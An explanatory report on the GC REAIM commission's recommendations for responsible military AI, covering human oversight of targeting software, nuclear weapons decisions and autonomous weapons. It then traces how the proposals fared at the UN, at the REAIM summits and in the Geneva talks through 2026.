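The first is a set of "team design moral patterns", which divide morally important tasks between people and machines. The software might sort the video while the officer judges whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. But sorting has moral consequences too. If the software leaves out a school bus, even a careful officer will judge the harm from incomplete information. The division can also fail under pressure, when the software hands over a decision with ten seconds left to make it.

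The second technique sets moral limits in advance. Engineers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. A "moral operational design domain" adds ethical conditions. For example, the ministry could forbid proposals within 500 metres of a hospital. But this limit depends on the software having an accurate map of hospitals, and a clinic that moved into a basement last week will not be on it. Dorsey's objection to fixed casualty thresholds also applies here, because officers may treat everything outside the forbidden zone as approved.

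A third option is to give operators signals that help them contest an output. The screen could show that the software was trained on few examples of this type of vehicle, or that the radio evidence contradicts the video. These signals counteract automation bias, but only if they are accurate and operators have time to use them. Most tired operators will approve an output if approving it takes one click and objecting requires filling in a form with 12 questions.

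Finally, the software can flag hard choices and pass them to a person. This is the least reliable of the four techniques, because the software must first detect which choices are hard. It may match a wedding convoy to a military column with high confidence and raise no flag, and the officer may then take the missing flag to mean that the case is easy. If the software is made so sensitive that it flags every second target, people learn to ignore the warnings.

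These techniques are most useful when people can test them under realistic conditions before relying on them, and least useful in a fast battle in an unfamiliar place, the situation that worries the commission most.

### Companies and the governments that buy from them

The final layer contains guidance for states, armed forces and industry. Some of it repeats the other layers, which the commission says is deliberate.

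Companies make many of the important choices about military AI. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that they shape the technology long before deployment and calls a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour vital for states. In the artillery case, the company had chosen the training data and the screen layout before the ministry saw a demonstration.

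GC REAIM asks developers to apply responsibility by design so that their products do not contribute to breaches of human rights or humanitarian law. It asks governments to support this with incentives and to identify points where they can intervene. For example, a government can make payment depend on independent tests or refuse bids from companies that will not share their records.

A large military power can impose such terms more easily than a small one. The commission observes that private firms increasingly control the datasets, advanced models and cloud services behind AI. A country that buys 20 licences for a finished product may have to accept the seller's word about how it works. The proposed expert network could help if its members shared test results, but sellers and armed forces would both have reasons to keep them secret.

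### Human control of nuclear weapons

The second core recommendation is the most specific of the five, but its wording is inconsistent. According to its heading, states should agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control, but according to its explanation, "either national policy declarations or an international agreement" would be enough.

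A policy declaration does not normally bind a state, and the next government can replace it. But in 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly stating that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. That ruling depended on France's intention to be bound, and the commission's explanation of its recommendation does not require such an intention. A government could therefore follow the explanation without meeting the requirement in its heading.

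The commission also overstates how far the nuclear powers have already agreed. The explanation refers to the positions of "several nuclear powers", while a footnote lists commitments from all five recognised ones (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom). The evidence is good for all except Russia. The United States, the United Kingdom and France stated the policy together in 2022, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on it in November 2024, as GC REAIM notes.

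It is doubtful whether Russia has made such a statement. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that in May 2024 the American official Paul Dean was still inviting Russia and China to make one. Russia Matters' *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* summarises a study that found that all five powers stressed human oversight, but that the degree was unclear. Russian doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which implies human control but includes no commitment about AI.

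Russia made a clearer statement only after the commission had closed. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it wrote that it ensures a decisive role for human involvement and judgement in the field of nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. *Messages from Moscow*, a newsletter, says its writer had not seen the line elsewhere. Even this statement describes Russia's current practice without promising to continue it. The count of five also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

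A binding agreement on authorisation would still cover only the last step. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), argues that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* gives the example of commanders under pressure who receive a menu of options from an algorithm. A president who chooses freely from such a menu has formal control, but the software may have left out the option to wait.

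The commission describes some of these dangers in its analysis of nuclear stability, but its core recommendation covers only decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the political principle into operational safeguards. Such safeguards could include a minimum time for deliberation or a second source of warning that does not use AI.

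### Autonomous weapons

Neither the principles nor the core recommendations call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Yun's foreword mentions red lines, but his example is nuclear decision-making.

GC REAIM accepts that some weapons would be unlawful in all circumstances. Weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or that cause unnecessary suffering, are already illegal, with or without AI. The commission also describes growing international support for a "two-tier" approach, under which states would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. It quotes a UN advisory body that wanted clear red lines, including one against relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously, but does not make this one of its own core recommendations.

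The footnotes show how the commission handled its members' differences. It cites Stuart Russell's article on why the world must ban AI weapons as a source on cheap attack drones, next to an article by Michael Horowitz. It cites Mary Ellen O'Connell's article on a legal and ethical duty to ban autonomous weapons to support a sentence about users' ability to obey the law. The commission does not adopt either article's call for a ban. Sofia Romansky, who maintained the text, discussed the difficulty of reaching consensus in an episode of Assaad's podcast *Responsible Bytes*.

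Parts of the commission's analysis would support tighter limits than it recommends. The commission writes that AI systems cannot interpret intent, assess context or take precautions. The law requires precautions before an attack, so on this view people would have to take all of them before they switch the weapon on. That is feasible for a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles on the open sea. It is much harder for a drone that searches a city for several hours, because civilians move after the launch. The first core recommendation is to define unlawful uses, and a state could follow it and either prohibit or permit the drone.

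The agreed language might also fail in negotiations. The commission borrowed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from the draft text of the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia has opposed nearly identical wording in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

### The criticism that compliance is not enough

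Some critics, including the political theorist Elke Schwarz, object to the whole approach of making military AI compliant. Her September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, criticizes the wider debate, in which she counts responsibility by design as one of several important initiatives. She argues that these initiatives mainly concern what a system must do to satisfy humanitarian law and other legal requirements. In her view, a lawful act can still be unethical, and a flexible label such as "responsible AI" can empty ethics of its meaning. She would ask whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future.

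Suppose the artillery software passes every review and allows a brigade to attack 100 targets a day instead of ten. If each strike is lawful and kills one civilian on average, daily civilian deaths rise from ten to 100. Total civilian deaths might still fall if the war ended much sooner. A review of the software alone cannot show whether the total would rise or fall, or whether leaders with such software would go to war more readily.

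The commission has a reasonable answer. Its first principle includes peace and future generations, and its idea of responsibility goes beyond the law. The report discusses escalation and repeats that states may use force only as a last resort. At the first stage of the lifecycle, officials have to examine a system's political and ethical trade-offs, so they can decide not to build it. Armed forces are already buying AI, and better tests and training will benefit civilians even if nobody slows the wider trend.

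This answers the charge that the commission reduced ethics to law. It only partly answers the charge about growing violence, because the lifecycle checks apply to one system at a time. A ministry could approve 50 systems, each for good reasons, and end up with an army that can start and expand a war much more easily. The permanent dialogue would be a natural place to discuss that danger, but none of the five core recommendations calls for governments to assess the combined effect of their purchases.

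## What happened to the proposals at the UN and the REAIM summits

By December 2026, states and the UN had taken or planned several steps that resembled the commission's ideas. States had voted at the UN for a "structured dialogue" on military AI, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) had opened a centre of expertise, and Kenya was due to host a fourth REAIM summit. It is hard to show that the commission caused any of this. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits and supported the commission, also led the UN resolutions, so similar ideas would probably have reached the UN without the commission.

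### The submission to the Secretary-General

The General Assembly began to consider military AI only in 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. On 24 December it adopted resolution 79/239 on the recommendation of its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The draft resolution, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), lists the United States among its sponsors. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life and asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to report on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, focusing on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons.

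GC REAIM submitted its views in the spring of 2025. *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which commissioner Thompson Chengeta first drafted, describes both benefits and dangers of AI. For example, AI could help inspectors verify arms control agreements, but governments could also use it for repression at home.

The submission mentioned two ideas that members had discussed, though neither was a finished proposal. One was an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", presumably modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies. If one country's unmanned boat rammed another country's ship, such an agreement might help both governments treat the collision as a malfunction rather than an attack. The other was a committee or consortium that would issue guidelines on testing AI systems.

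Guterres published his report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, in June 2025. The Assembly had asked him to summarise the views of states and to print everyone else's in an annex. The commission's text is therefore in the annex, as one of 12 contributions from civil society, and the summary does not draw on it. The commission appears in the summary only once, in a list of initiatives that states had mentioned, with just a note that it was expected to publish a report. UNIDIR and the universities of Southern Denmark and Utrecht, which all employed advisers to the commission, also contributed to the annex.

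| Subject | The commission's submission | The Secretary-General's report |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Some members called AI in nuclear command, control and communications a red line | Guterres urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans make any decision on nuclear use |
| Human control | Promoted "context-appropriate human judgement" | Some states supported similar wording; others found it poorly defined |
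| Terminology | Asked for precise terms and described a taxonomy in preparation | States named shared definitions as a priority for future talks |
| Incidents between autonomous systems | Mentioned a possible agreement | No such agreement; Guterres encouraged regional confidence-building measures |
| Testing | Mentioned a possible international body | No such body; several states stressed testing throughout a system's life |
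| Swarms of anti-personnel weapons | Warned that they could become weapons of mass destruction | Not mentioned |
| Future talks | Asked for multilateral dialogue without naming a forum | Guterres recommended a dedicated process, to begin with steps in the General Assembly |

The two documents agree mostly on points that many governments had already made, so the agreement is weak evidence that one influenced the other. The commission's more distinctive ideas (the incidents agreement, the testing body and the warning about swarms) are missing from the summary and from Guterres's conclusions. On future talks, Guterres went further than the submission. The commission recommended a permanent dialogue only in September, three months after his report, so if either influenced the other on this point, it is more likely that Guterres influenced the commission.

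Only 31 states sent Guterres their views, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) suggests that states have better developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI more broadly. The commission's final report was meant to help fill this gap.

### The launch and the UN votes of autumn 2025

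South Korea chaired a high-level debate on AI in the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 and, as Bruun and colleagues describe, used it to present GC REAIM's final report. According to HCSS, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced the publication there. The debate was an exchange of views, and South Korea did not intend it to produce a decision.

On 16 October the Dutch government and the commission held a side event during the First Committee's session. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, praised the report's practical guidance for states, its accessible account of the technology and its idea of responsibility by design. She said the report's "real value will be measured by the actions it inspires" and welcomed its proposal for a permanent dialogue, which, according to UNODA, echoed Guterres's own recommendation.

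Nakamitsu also praised the report's red lines, but she credited the commission with stricter recommendations than it had made. According to UNODA's account, she listed a prohibition on AI that selects and engages targets autonomously, which was not one of the commission's core recommendations. She also spoke of a call for a legally binding instrument on nuclear decisions, although the commission had explained that it would accept national declarations. The commissioner Michael Horowitz described the nuclear recommendation in the same way at the event.

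The Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, invited feedback on the commission's report and pointed to a new draft resolution on military AI. Although the Dutch government had created the commission, it chose another document as the starting point for that resolution. Its general statement to the First Committee, *UNGA 1C80*, proposed three days of informal talks in 2026 with Guterres's report "as the basis for new discussions". A practical reason to prefer his report was that it summarised the positions of governments, including Russia and China, while the commission's contained the judgement of 18 individuals.

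The draft had 63 co-sponsors when the Netherlands introduced it, according to a United Nations transcript. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the First Committee approved it on 6 November. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China voted in favour. The United States had sponsored the first resolution a year earlier, before its change of government.

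The Assembly also voted on human control of nuclear weapons, the subject of the commission's most specific recommendation. According to the United Nations record, the resolution demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia voted against it. The first three had already declared that humans should decide on nuclear use, but the resolution covers whole systems, not only that decision. A government can promise that its president will decide on a launch and still want to automate parts of the network that carries the order. The commission's narrower recommendation would be easier for these governments to accept, but the vote shows that they are likely to oppose anything much broader.

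Some signs suggest that people outside the UN noticed the final report. A Dutch government letter to the Tweede Kamer mentions it, and Bruun and colleagues include its launch in their survey of the year. Vincent Boulanin, one of Bruun's co-authors, was an adviser to the commission. Two other advisers, Assaad and Dorsey, developed related ideas about system design in their paper for Perry World House, a centre that Horowitz directs. These links show that the commission's members kept working on its themes. A defence ministry rewriting its purchasing rules because of the report would be much stronger evidence of its influence.

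### The summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. It was originally scheduled for September 2025, and the commission had planned its report around that date. The postponement gave governments more than four months to read the report. It also meant that the commission had closed before the summit, so its members could attend only as individuals or for their own institutions, not on the commission's behalf as in Seoul.

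UNIDIR prepared for the summit with its study of the 2025 regional consultations, which South Korea and Spain paid for. Yasmin Afina, who wrote the study, and Giacomo Persi Paoli, who reviewed it, had both advised the commission. They therefore remained involved in the process after the commission closed, but their work was to study governments' views rather than promote the commission's advice.

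The replies to Guterres also included regional views. Argentina, for instance, wanted human control and help for countries that are behind in the technology, but warned against early rules that could hold back the independent development of defensive technology. States also cited regional work, including a 2025 joint statement on military AI by Southeast Asian defence ministers and a 2024 declaration by defence ministers of the Americas.

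Only 35 of the 80 states, not including the United States or China, signed the list of recommendations at the end of the summit, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. About 60 states had endorsed the Seoul Blueprint on the day. Late endorsements may still raise the new total, but the drop to 35 is too large for administrative delays to explain.

One of the recommendations is that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail. The commission had also called for risk assessment, but the idea is so common in this field that the similarity is only weak evidence of the commission's influence.

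### The Geneva exchanges and the decisions of 2026

Resolution 80/58 called for informal talks, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first meeting of their kind under UN auspices. Governments, companies and researchers took part, but the United States stayed away.

Recent wars made the discussion more concrete than the commission's had been. Speakers described the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Many participants feared that such software speeds up decisions and leaves commanders less time for informed judgement, which could lead to escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths. The commission had given the same warning about decision-support systems.

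The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the participants agreed only that they should keep talking. Neither Klare nor Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* mentions the commission's report in describing the meeting. Delegates may still have used the report, but it was not prominent enough to appear in either account.

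According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. Such a group is a formal negotiating or study body that any UN member may join. Several states wanted it to focus on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. The second topic closely resembles responsibility by design, but Just Security does not trace it to the commission.

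The mandate for the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva was due to end in 2026, and the states in charge of the talks would decide on the next step in November. The First Committee met in October, so states had to choose between starting a new process before they knew what would happen to the Geneva talks and waiting another year.

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, which sounds more ambitious than another informal exchange but less ambitious than a working group with a mandate to produce recommendations.

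Three weeks later, the 128 states in the autonomous weapons talks agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted negotiations on a binding ban. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the outcome as more talks without a firm commitment. States will therefore discuss autonomous weapons separately from other military AI for at least two more years.

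### The permanent dialogue and the expert network

GC REAIM (2025) made two institutional proposals: a permanent dialogue, starting with a yearly REAIM meeting, and a central network of experts.

The dialogue now partly exists, at the REAIM summits and at the UN. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027. *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027* (Etyang, 2026) reports that it will focus on putting responsible AI into practice through training, stronger institutions and international cooperation. The gap between summits has shortened from 19 months to 17 and now 14, which is close to annual. Each summit still depends on a government volunteering to host, and some observers had expected A Coruña to be the last, according to Just Security. The UN's structured dialogue is open to more states, but a permanent dialogue would need a mandate that lasts beyond a single round of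 talks.

The nearest equivalent to the expert network is the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR launched in Geneva on 17 June 2026. It combines research, dialogue and help for states that lack expertise. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that all five recognised nuclear powers have funded it. Two of them, the United States and Russia, had voted against resolution 80/58, so they apparently consider funding research less risky than a political process.

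In October the centre announced a forum for people from all relevant sectors, a voluntary framework for responsible industry behaviour, and a project on the misuse of AI by armed groups. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. The industry framework could fill a gap in the commission's work, since almost none of its members came from industry.

The centre carries out several tasks that the commission wanted its network to do, and Persi Paoli leads UNIDIR's programme on security and technology. But there is no published evidence that UNIDIR founded the centre in response to the commission's recommendation. UNIDIR has announced research and meetings, but the centre lacks the shared records of test results and failures that the commission proposed. An army that discovered a targeting program mistook ambulances for troop carriers could use such records to warn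 the program's other users.

The commission wanted the network to work with two new UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly set the terms for both in August 2025. The panel's 40 members report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, while the dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss cooperation. Bruun and colleagues state that both mandates cover only non-military AI, but *The artificial intelligence we want*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), says that the panel will warn about the use of AI in autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues are more reliable here because they examine the mandates in detail and explain that the UN deliberately keeps military and non-military AI apart.

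This limits what the partnership could achieve. The panel could study why language models give confident false answers, which matters to a military staff as much as to a hospital. But it could not examine how well such models choose targets, so a military expert network would have to do that.

### Whether the UN or REAIM should lead

The main argument for the UN is that every state can take part. REAIM's organisers did not invite Russia, and many other states have never endorsed its documents. Some governments told Guterres that initiatives outside the UN could split the debate and ignore the views of states not involved. Guterres recommended a UN process, as did most states at the Geneva exchanges, and China supported the idea. An article in Just Security also favours a working group and warns against overlapping processes, because states of all sizes already find it hard to take part properly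 in the UN's many working groups.

Russia also prefers the UN. It called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others. It proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, which decides by consensus and would therefore let Russia block any result. In 2026 the commission could not meet formally because the United States objected to putting emerging technologies on its agenda.

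The United States rejects any UN role, arguing that settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the same way, and this is one of the better arguments for keeping the summits. A UN process without the United States would leave out a country whose forces already use AI to find targets. Supporters of the UN reply that a forum is universal if every state may join, even if some don't, and that a later American government could return.

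The Netherlands and South Korea want to keep both forums, and they lead the UN resolutions while continuing to support the REAIM summits. Kenya has joined them by offering to host one. They argue that companies, researchers and armed forces can take part more fully at REAIM than in a meeting of diplomats. The commission was founded on the same belief. Its submission listed the exclusion of important groups and the lack of trust between governments and companies as obstacles to governing military AI.

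Support for the two forums has moved in opposite directions, with 171 votes for the latest UN resolution and 35 signatures in A Coruña. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because voting for more talks commits a government to little, while signing at the summit meant endorsing a list of recommendations. A UN process that tried to agree on the same content would meet the same resistance. Several states told Guterres that they oppose the idea of norms for "responsible" development and use because there is no consensus on it.

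The decision-making rules may matter more than the choice of forum. Under majority voting, states could adopt recommendations over the objections of Russia and the United States, which might then ignore them. A consensus rule could bring both countries into the talks, as Just Security suggests, but either could then block any result, as has happened for years in the autonomous weapons talks.

The commission left the choice of forum open by proposing a yearly REAIM meeting that could later move into the UN, so supporters of either forum can cite its report. If the summits continue alongside a UN dialogue, they will need a purpose of their own. Just Security proposes that the Nairobi summit start by giving countries of the Global South better access to the companies and other groups that develop the technology.
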